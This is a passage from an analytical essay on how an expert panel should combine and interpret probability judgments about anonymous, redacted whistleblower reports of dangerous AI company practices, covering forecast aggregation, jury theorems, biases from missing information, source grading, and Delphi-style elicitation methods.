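*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes a second cause, which is random error near the ends of the scale. An expert whose careful view would be 2% can easily say 20% by mistake but can't err as far in the other direction, so random mistakes pull the mean towards one half. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the average of log odds either.

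The usual correction is *extremising*, which moves the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. One method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2.5, odds of 0.50 become 0.50^2.5 ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1/6, so the correction cancels a warning that the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool would all have triggered.

But this version pushes the figure away from one half, and one half has no special meaning when dangerous practices are rare. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that the push should start from the overall frequency of the event. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, a forecast of 30% means that the forecaster has seen some sign of rain, and combining several such signs should raise the figure. Likewise, if 10% of practices are dangerous, four of the five experts have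 found the report at least somewhat alarming, and the fifth has learned nothing from it. Extremising from the base-rate odds *O*₀ gives

*O*₀ × (*O*/*O*₀)^2.5 = 1/9 × (0.50 × 9)^2.5 ≈ 4.8

or a probability of 0.83. The same answers and the same power therefore give 15% or 83%, depending on the starting point. I would take the second calculation to be the right one in principle, except that nobody knows the base rate. A base rate of 20% would give 59%, and one of 2% would give 98%.

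Whoever combines the judgments must also choose the power. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula with one adjustable parameter and uses forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. A new panel on AI practices has no comparable record to base that choice on.

### How much evidence the experts share

Whether to extremise at all depends on why the experts' answers differ. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each sees one flip, which lands heads, and each correctly says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is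 4/5. An aggregator who has only the two forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

Their *partial information framework* generalises the example. Each forecaster is calibrated but uses only part of the available information, and forecasts differ because those parts differ. The ideal combined forecast is the one that somebody holding all the parts would make. In the version that they work out mathematically, the information consists of many tiny pieces of evidence for or against the event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Suppose each of *N* forecasters uses a share *δ* of the information, and any two have a proportion *λ* of their evidence in common. The average then needs multiplying by

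*γ*√(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*)

The multiplier applies on the probit scale, which turns a probability into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. For five experts who each use a tenth of the information, the multiplier is 6.7 if they share no evidence, 1.7 if they share half of it and about 1.1 if they share 90%. In the running example, extremising the pooled log odds by a factor of 1.1 would give 32% if the starting point is one half, or 37% if it is a base rate of 10%. Extremising is hardly worth arguing over when experts share that much evidence.

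Experts who all read the same redacted text probably belong near that end of the scale. They may still have different background knowledge, for instance if one has tested models for hacking ability and another has built monitoring systems, and there is a case for some extremising when they do. But the framework also assumes that the forecasters start from the same prior probability. If the expert at 0.80 chose that figure only because they believe AI companies are usually reckless, it reflects a different prior and adds no evidence to the others'.

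The framework has some support from real forecasts. Satopää and colleagues applied it to predictions about 123 events by 44 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their method had a Brier score of 0.123, slightly better than the logarithmic pool's 0.128. The mean scored 0.132, and always giving the overall frequency would have scored 0.152. Satopää and colleagues also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, which they attribute to the members' extensive knowledge and their habit of sharing it.

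At the other extreme, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities when each has entirely private evidence, with an adjustment for the prior they share. With a base rate of 10%, the five answers would imply a more than 99% probability of danger. That follows from the assumption of separate evidence, but it would be absurd for five people reading the same page.

No formula can recover this missing information from the probabilities alone. Earlier work found that, even under natural assumptions, no such formula is guaranteed to do better than following one expert chosen at random. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking the experts further questions can overcome this limit. A panel can do this informally by having each expert list the facts from outside the report that changed their estimate. If the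 lists differ, the organisers can share the facts with the whole panel, which is safer than guessing a power.

### Why larger panels soon stop helping

Shared evidence also limits what an organiser gains by recruiting more people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If every expert's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* experts is as precise as the average of

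*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. However large the panel becomes, this number can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

When the correlation between experts is 0.3, going from five experts to twenty adds the equivalent of only 0.7 of an independent expert. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.3. An organiser with time to spare should therefore look for people with different training and employers before adding more of the same kind.

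Deference to a prominent colleague also makes experts' votes correlated. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates models of such "opinion leaders" into standard correlation measures. In a simple version, each expert copies the leader's vote half the time and otherwise votes independently, with the same accuracy as the leader. Any two followers' votes then have a correlation of 0.25, even if the followers never speak to each other.

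### Majorities and the jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that votes are independent and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which must be above one half. Under those conditions, larger (odd-numbered) groups are more likely to reach the right answer by majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is almost always right.

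Independence is the condition that a panel is most likely to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that secret voting isn't enough to ensure it, because people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Shared evidence is one of the main examples it gives of such a reason.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, model jurors who are independent only in how they interpret a common body of evidence. As the jury grows, its majority verdict comes closer to the best possible reading of that evidence, but that reading can be wrong. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

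Suppose that 80% of redacted reports support the correct conclusion, and that each expert reads a report correctly 90% of the time. A single expert would then be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, since misreading a misleading report gives the right answer by chance). If five experts each had that accuracy and made errors independently, their majority would be right 89% of the time. If all five read the same report, their majority would be right only 79% of the time, and adding more experts could not raise that above 80%. If the intermediary instead obtained one more detail that made 90% of reports support the correct conclusion, the majority of the same five experts would be right 89% of the time.

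The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time have a 93.8% chance of producing a correct majority, but that an 8–6 majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right. By the same formula, a 3–2 majority on a panel of five is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single member, while a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time.

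These figures don't account for which side won. If only 10% of practices are dangerous and the votes reflect the report alone, a 4–1 vote for danger means a 59% probability that the practice is dangerous. A panel that announces only "the majority found the practice dangerous" leaves out both the vote split and this probability.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Suppose that the practice is dangerous if two premises are both true: the model is capable of serious harm, and effective safeguards are absent. Three experts vote as follows:

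| | Model capable of harm? | Safeguards absent? | Practice dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts both premises by 2 to 1 but rejects the conclusion of danger by 2 to 1, even though the premises together imply it. The majority's three answers therefore contradict one another, although each expert's own answers are consistent. Legal scholars first described this problem, called the *doctrinal paradox*, in courts with several judges.

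Voting on the premises catches more dangerous practices than voting on the conclusion, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose each expert is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently of everything else. When both premises are true, a panel of three detects the danger 61% of the time if it votes on the premises and 49% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. When only one premise is true, the false-alarm rates are 17% and 11%, respectively. If every safe practice has exactly one true premise and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, voting on the premises is better whenever more than about 8% of practices are dangerous.

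A larger panel makes the difference starker. Each expert recognises both true premises only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, slightly less than half. As the panel grows, a vote on the conclusion therefore misses nearly every dangerous practice, while votes on the premises become nearly always right. (The votes must be independent, so shared evidence would weaken the advantage.)

The paradox is less severe when experts give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If each yes in the two premise columns becomes 0.8, each no becomes 0.2, and each expert considers the premises independent, the experts' probabilities of danger are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.32. Averaging the probabilities for each premise first gives 0.6 for both, and multiplying these gives 0.36. Both results are above the threshold of 1/6, so the order of the steps no longer changes the decision. *Probabilistic opinion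 pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops the approach of pooling judgments on the basic questions first and using the results to constrain the rest. However, the multiplication assumes independence, which may not hold because companies with more capable models might also be more likely to have safeguards.

If the reporter can find out whether the safeguards exist, the panel should give conditional verdicts instead of voting on that premise.

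### When to publish the spread

Each rule suits a different kind of panel:

| Rule | Result for the five experts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | A fair compromise matters more than the best use of the evidence |
| Median | 0.30 | An outlier is more likely to be mistaken than well informed |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.33 | The experts share their evidence, and mean it when they give extreme answers |
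| Pool extremised from a 10% base rate, power 2.5 | 0.83 | The experts hold different evidence, and the base rate and power are about right |
| Majority vote at 1/6 | Warn, 4 to 1 | Everyone who uses the verdict accepts that threshold |

For experts who have read the same redacted text, the logarithmic pool with a limit on extreme answers is a reasonable default, and the median is a useful check on it. At a threshold of 1/6, the pool, the median and the mean are all high enough to justify a warning, so a regulator with that threshold loses little by seeing only one number. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 1/3. The mean is then above the threshold, the median is below it, and the logarithmic pool is almost exactly on it. The choice of formula would then determine whether a warning is justified, so the panel should publish all five answers.

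The panel should also publish the individual estimates when the experts are answering for different situations. If the expert who estimated 0.80 assumed that nobody monitors the model and the other four assumed that somebody does, the combined figure of 0.36 doesn't represent any expert's estimate for either situation.

The evidence could support a probability outside the range from 0.10 to 0.80, since two forecasters who both say 2/3 can together justify 4/5. A narrow range can also mislead. If the redaction removed the one alarming fact, all five experts might answer between 0.04 and 0.06 because none of them saw it.

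## Experiments on missing details and unnamed sources

An expert who knows that a report leaves something out can allow for the gap, for example by giving a conditional verdict. In experiments, people often make no such allowance, even when the researchers have just told them what is missing. In other conditions, people who know about a gap become unwilling to judge at all.

### Hearing only one side

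A redacted report normally gives one side of a dispute, since nobody has asked the company for its reply. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students, who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually. Some of the predictors read only neutral background, some also read one side's arguments, and some read everything. For each case, the researchers reminded those with partial information that the jurors had seen more. They also kept all the facts in the background, so the missing arguments were easy to guess.

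The students still leaned towards the side they had heard. On average, students predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff if they read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 if they read only the defendant's, and 11.3 if they read both. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the groups that heard only one side was 4.9 votes, up from 2.8.

Hearing only one side also made students slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the range averaged 10.4 votes for students who had heard one side and 11.1 for those who had heard both. The students who had heard one side should have given wider ranges, because they had less information.

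In a further experiment with 149 students, a single question removed much of the bias. Half the students first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two sides' readers was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that people neglect the other side mainly because they don't stop to think about it.

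An intermediary could ask a panel to rate how strong the company's reply is likely to be before anyone gives a probability. This would take almost no effort, but it might help the panel less than it helped the students, because the company's best reply may be a test result that no outsider could guess.

Passing on a weak reply could be worse than passing on none. Other experiments have found that hearing a weak case for one side often makes people more confident in the opposite side, even when the case is judged on its own to support the first side slightly. If the intermediary adds a bland public statement from the company, experts may treat its weakness as evidence of danger, although the company wrote it without knowing about the allegation.

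### Omissions that serve somebody

In Milgrom's argument about the salesman, buyers assume that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how far people reason this way, using a laboratory game in which one player chooses whether to disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

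Suppose that salesmen with products of quality 1 to 4, on Milgrom's scale of 1 to 10, stay silent. If those four qualities are equally common, the average quality of a silent salesman's product is 2.5. A buyer who only partly accounts for the silence and guesses 4 will overpay, which makes silence profitable.

A panel risks being too unsuspicious of missing details when the company has had a chance to disclose them, for instance in a safety report that covers several hazards but skips one. Experts may read that report too favorably. If the reporter left out details to raise alarm, the same lack of suspicion makes the panel too worried, because the missing details are more likely to be reassuring. It is also hard to give panels repeated feedback, because a service like Third Opinion seldom learns how a case turned out.

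### Feeling ignorant

Missing information can also put people off. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn whose mixture they don't know, and they have the same preference when black is the winning colour. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argued that it comes from comparison, either with a clearer bet or with people who know more. In their studies, people avoided the vague bet when they evaluated it next to a clear one, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they evaluated it alone.

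Later tests have had mixed results. In *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, Dolan and Jones asked 93 people to value gambles with a range of likelihoods. The participants played one of the gambles for real, and the findings did not support the hypothesis.

If Fox and Tversky are right, experts will be more reluctant to judge a redacted report when they see it next to a fully documented one, or when a fellow panellist has built the type of safeguard in question. Organisers can make both comparisons less likely by sending reports one at a time and collecting first answers privately, which is worth doing anyway.

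Reluctance to bet is different from a low probability. An expert may think 31% is the best estimate and still prefer to answer "not enough information". The recipient will then probably do nothing, which is a mistake if the decision threshold is 1/6, because 31% is above it.

### The appeal of secrets

Secrecy can also make the remaining details more persuasive. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they rated government documents as higher in quality when the documents were supposedly secret. In a New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers describe an experiment that used two real policy papers from 1995 on whether the United States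 should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They write that people rate identical information as more accurate and reliable when it is labeled "secret".

A reporter who writes "I can't describe the safeguards because they are a trade secret" may produce a similar effect without meaning to. Experts would then give too much weight to the details the report does contain, whether alarming or reassuring. Suppose the base rate of danger is 10% and the effect leads an expert to treat a likelihood ratio of 4 as 6. An alarming detail then raises the probability of danger to 40% instead of 31%. A reassuring detail with a ratio of 1/4, treated as 1/6, lowers the probability to 1.8% instead of 2.7%.

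Unnamed speakers can gain from secrecy too. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments on nationally representative samples and concluded that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for military force by leading people to infer that it will succeed. But an unnamed official speaks with a government's authority. An unnamed employee has something comparable only if the intermediary confirms where they work, and trade secrets may impress people less than state secrets.

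### Why one correction cannot fix every panel

A fixed adjustment can't offset all of these tendencies, because they push in different directions. Suppose careful experts with the same information would put the danger at 31%. One panel has read only the reporter's argument and says 45%. Another has relied on the company's published safety report, missed the significance of an omission, and says 20%. Multiplying the first panel's odds by 0.55 lowers its estimate to 31%. The same correction lowers the second panel's estimate from 20% to 12%, which is below 1/6, and so cancels a justified warning.

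The organisers therefore have to work out which tendency is likely in each case and address it. If the report is one-sided, they can ask the panel how the company would probably reply. They can also say who decided to leave out each detail, and write "not available" instead of "secret" where that would do. It is uncertain how much any of this would help, because none of these experiments was about AI. The students in Brenner and colleagues' experiment also read only a few paragraphs about each lawsuit, whereas AI experts may spend days on a question in their own field.

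### Anonymous and named allegations

Professionals may believe an allegation less when it is anonymous, regardless of how anonymity affects the report's likelihood ratio. Several experiments have tested whether they do.

For several years the best-known answer came from the accounting researchers James Hunton and Jacob Rose, who reported that members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee companies' accounts, gave less weight to anonymous whistleblowers. The journal retracted their paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), a university investigation had found that Hunton fabricated data in two other studies, and he did not show that the data for this one were genuine. Rose, who had asked for the retraction, said he no longer had confidence in any data Hunton had collected.

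The conclusion could still be true, but the paper is no longer evidence for it. Journals retracted more than 30 of Hunton's papers in 2015, and *Self regulation of the academic accounting literature* warns of a knock-on effect on later work that relied on them. Readers who see a claim that anonymous reports lack credibility should check its source.

Rose also co-wrote a similar study without Hunton. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, asked 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit to evaluate a report of false accounting from either an anonymous or a named source. The executives found the anonymous reports significantly less credible. In some versions of the report, the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which implied that the audit department was partly to blame, while in others he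 had got round the controls. The executives rated the reports that reflected badly on their own department as less credible, yet assigned more resources to investigating them.

One argument for using an outside panel is that it has no department to defend. The result also shows that a report with low credibility can still lead to action.

The most detailed results come from a doctoral thesis, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015). Young recruited 301 people, mostly from professional associations for compliance officers, accountants, auditors and fraud examiners. Each played an outside consultant to a fictional glass company and read messages between an investigator and an employee. The employee said the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices to move about $2 million of revenue into the previous year. Young varied whether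 the employee gave a name, how much information the first message contained, and how the employee responded when the investigator asked for more. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

| What the employee sent | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account, then no reply | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| Full account, then a reply with nothing new | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the account, then more on request | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
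| Half the account, then a reply with nothing new | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the account, then no reply | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

Anonymous reports scored about 72 on average across the five rows, and named ones about 79. The thesis gives the difference as more than 32 percentage points, but that is the sum of the five gaps. The average gap is 6.5 points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. Participants could also spend up to $100,000 on an investigation, and they allocated about $60,000 whether or not the employee gave a name.

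If we treat the ratings as probabilities, which is a stretch, the drop from 79% to 72% corresponds to cutting the likelihood ratio by about 30%. In the example with a base rate of 10%, this would lower a ratio of 4 to 2.8 and the probability of danger from 31% to 24%. A panel that discounted anonymous reports this much would still issue a warning at a threshold of 1/6.

Not answering a request for more information hurt scores the most. Anonymous employees who sent half the account and never replied scored nearly 16 points below named ones who did the same. Even a reply that added nothing helped anonymous employees, raising their scores by about 6 points after a full account and 7 after half of one. With about 30 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is slightly worrying, because a dishonest reporter can also send a polite reply.

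Young's data do not support the conclusion that two-way contact can make anonymous employees as credible as named ones. The test compared anonymous employees who supplied more information on request with named employees who sent a single message. The anonymous group scored 5.6 points lower, almost the same as the overall gap. Young treated the two groups as equally credible because the difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a gap of nearly 13 points to a slight advantage for the anonymous group. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, a later article by Young and four colleagues, also bases its argument for two-way contact on the absence of a significant difference.

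Neither Guthrie and colleagues nor Young could determine whether participants were right to discount anonymous reports, because the allegations were invented.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies try to separate doubts about a source from doubts about its information. British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty code* for this purpose during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. Each report gets two grades, a letter for the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and a number for the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Graders use F or 6 when they cannot judge the source or the information.

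The source's grade depends on its record, so a first-time reporter gets an F however convincing the report is. That is fairer than an E, which would imply that the reporter had misled people before.

Analysts have trouble grading a source's reliability separately from the information's credibility. They mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and they seem to use the first grade as a clue to the second. A reader who then treats the grades as two separate pieces of evidence counts the source's reputation twice.

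Interpreting the grades is also hard. In the 1970s, US Army researchers asked officers which of two graded reports pointed to the more likely event, and separately asked them to assign probabilities to the grades. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the officers' choices or failed to distinguish the two reports. More recently, 74 Canadian and British analysts, followed by a group of non-experts, rated the same combinations of grades twice. Their two ratings were closest when the grades were moderately consistent, and further apart when the grades clashed completely or matched exactly. Earlier, smaller experiments had found that people rated matching grades most consistently. Both sets of results suggest that people struggle to judge an improbable claim from a trusted source, or a claim from an untrusted source that others confirm.

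A panel can avoid part of this problem by giving the two judgments to different people. The intermediary, who has spoken to the reporter, can state what the reporter saw directly and whether anyone has confirmed the reporter's employment. The experts can judge how plausible the account is before they read that statement.

### When it helps to know less

Forensic scientists sometimes withhold information from examiners. Suppose an examiner comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's learns that the suspect has confessed. The confession is evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether the two prints match. If it sways the examiner in a close case, the court counts it twice, once as a confession and once as part of the examiner's opinion.

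The error can be large. Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 50 before either piece of evidence is considered, the confession has a likelihood ratio of 10, and an unbiased comparison of the prints has a ratio of 5. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability of guilt to 50%. If knowing about the confession leads the examiner to report the match as though its ratio were 20, the court arrives at 80% instead.

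One remedy is to reveal the evidence in a fixed order, which is called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner first records the features of the crime-scene print, then sees the suspect's print, and only then receives other relevant information. The written record shows what the examiner concluded at each stage, and so which piece of information changed their mind.

An intermediary could also hold back the reporter's own argument, sending the experts the bare facts first and the reasons for worry after they have answered. In Brenner and colleagues' first experiment, students who read only the neutral background mispredicted the jurors' vote by 21 percentage points on average. The average error was 22 points for students who also read the plaintiff's arguments and 18 for those who also read the defendant's, so the arguments improved accuracy little or not at all. But those arguments contained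 no new facts, whereas a reporter's reasons may include the technical point that matters most. A neutral summary can also mislead. In one of the videotaped cases, students who heard only the background predicted 13.0 votes for the plaintiff, while those who heard both sides predicted 9.6.

The company's name is harder to classify than a confession. It bears on danger because some developers are more careful than others, but it also brings in experts' admiration, rivalry and half-remembered news stories. Researchers have raised the same issue with language models by hiding the names of AI systems from the models. If experts would use the company's name to infer whether a model's monitoring works, which bears directly on the danger, the intermediary can ask the reporter about the monitoring and leave the name out.

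A company's name, like the number of users in the running example, may not be worth the risk to the reporter even if it is informative. Suppose the name of a careless company would double the odds of danger and the name of a careful one would halve them. With a base rate of 10% and a report whose likelihood ratio is 4, the probability of danger would be 47% for the careless company and 18% for the careful one. The name would not change the decision at a threshold of 1/6, which both probabilities exceed, but it would at 1/3, which only the careless company's probability exceeds.

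If the reporter agrees to reveal the company's name, the intermediary should collect the experts' verdicts before disclosing it, then ask anyone who changes their answer which fact about the company made the difference. An expert who raises an estimate from 31% to 47% and can't point to such a fact is probably reacting to the company's reputation.

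## Experiments on how panels should exchange views

Third Opinion can add a Delphi round, which takes time but lets experts revise their answers. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied whether such revision makes a panel's verdict more accurate, mostly with questions whose numerical answers they could check.

Many of the methods tested in these experiments hide panel members' names from one another so that experts can't defer to a famous colleague. This is separate from the reporter's anonymity, which is meant to keep the reporter from losing their job, and a panel can have either without the other. Evidence that hiding the experts' names improves their estimates therefore doesn't show whether an unnamed reporter should be believed.

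### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe the *Delphi method*, which they designed to get "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". In a typical version, an organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, then sends back a summary of the answers, usually the median and the two quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). The experts answer again, knowing where they stand in the group but not who gave which answer. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median of the final round's answers as the group's answer.

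*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a reason for each part of the procedure. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk, and using a formula for the final answer removes some of the pressure to conform. If the experts still disagree at the end, the organiser lets the disagreement stand and takes the median as the group's answer.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. Experts research the question and make a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks questions such as what could make the true figure higher or lower. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misread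 questions, and the facilitator doesn't seek agreement. Afterwards the experts make a second private estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates. The organisers report the individual estimates beside the average so that readers can see any remaining disagreement.

For quantities, IDEA asks four things in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the range holds the truth. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on each side. Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers rescale the ranges to a common one, such as 80%. Suppose an expert thinks that between 110 and 500 people are using the untested model inside the company, with a best estimate of 200 and 60% confidence in the range. The organisers stretch each side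 by 80/60:

lower end = 200 − (200 − 110) × 80/60 = 80

upper end = 200 + (500 − 200) × 80/60 = 600

Because a verdict on danger is a probability, IDEA drops the fourth question. Experts would otherwise have to say how confident they were that their own degree of belief lay between, say, 10% and 40%, a question few people can interpret. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

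SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for an agreed answer. Experts meet with a facilitator, review a summary of the evidence and privately write down their estimates. The facilitator turns each expert's estimates into a probability distribution, and the group discusses why the distributions differ before agreeing on one. Members needn't give up their own opinions, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. If the question is about a quantity, the agreed distribution can be wide enough to give weight to two experts who still disagree. On a yes-or-no question, the group would have to agree on a single probability, which wouldn't show the disagreement unless the organisers also published the private estimates.

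### Comparisons with meetings and plain averages

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups did better than a plain statistical combination of individual estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

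That is a good record, although a count of wins doesn't show how large they were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the laboratory version of Delphi differs a lot from the original, for instance in how much the panellists know and what feedback they get. Some critics were much harsher. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by the RAND Corporation, where Delphi began, concluded that nobody should use the method until experiments had established its principles.

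In Dalkey's own experiments at RAND, the participants were mostly students, and the questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students each answered half of 20 questions by discussion and the other half by questionnaire. The discussion groups worked quite systematically, choosing a leader at random, listing what they knew, and producing estimates in several ways before trying to agree. The questionnaire median was still more accurate on 13 questions, against seven for the discussion, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

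In a second experiment, 23 people answered questions alone, then revised their answers after seeing the group's median and quartiles. The median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. The participants then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered again. This time the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which groups forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them and less accurate on two. Campbell then asked all the groups to meet and agree on some of the forecasts. The meetings worsened the Delphi groups' answers in seven of nine cases, but improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. These are tiny numbers, but it makes sense that discussion would help less once people have learned what the others think.

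Discussion does better in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), which tested established work groups on four real sales forecasts. All four techniques it tried, including Delphi and a consensus discussion, were more accurate than an average of the members' earlier forecasts. Those earlier forecasts were biased. Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares, but discussion might if a colleague points it out.

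The test most like an expert panel is *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which asked marine scientists and others to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Participants were split into eight groups, which discussed their estimates by email. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. Before the discussion, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042 and the typical group average had a score of 0.031. After the discussion, the typical group average had a score of 0.027.

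So most of the gain over a single expert came from averaging, which needs no discussion. An individual can also improve just by moving towards the group's average, without bringing the group anything new. Because all eight groups discussed the questions, the study can't show how much they would have improved by thinking again without discussion. The discussion did seem to make the groups' uncertainty more realistic. Their 80% ranges contained the true answer about 69% of the time before it and 77% after.

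Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, all but one member of a group put the starfish density at 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Taking the median would have limited the outlier's effect without any discussion.

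### Why agreement can grow faster than accuracy

In RAND's original Delphi exercise, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The spread narrowed from a factor of 100 to a factor of about two, but nobody knows whether the true number was anywhere near the final range.

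Dalkey's almanac questions had known answers, so he could compare how much agreement and accuracy grew. After one round of feedback, the group's median answer became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened. But the spread of answers shrank far more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much.

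In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, so the spread was a rough guide to how wrong the group might be. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than it had in the first round, so someone who judged a second-round verdict by how closely the experts agreed would trust it too much.

The further students' answers were from the median, the more they tended to change them. Distance from the truth also mattered, but much less. If everyone had simply moved towards the median, the median would not have changed. It improved partly because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. As the less accurate students moved towards the group, the average moved towards the answers of those who had not changed theirs.

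Exchanging estimates can therefore improve a group's answer or merely make the group agree, depending on who gives way. The five experts who judged the early internal use of the untested model could revise their answers in several ways:

| How the experts revise | Answers | Mean | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
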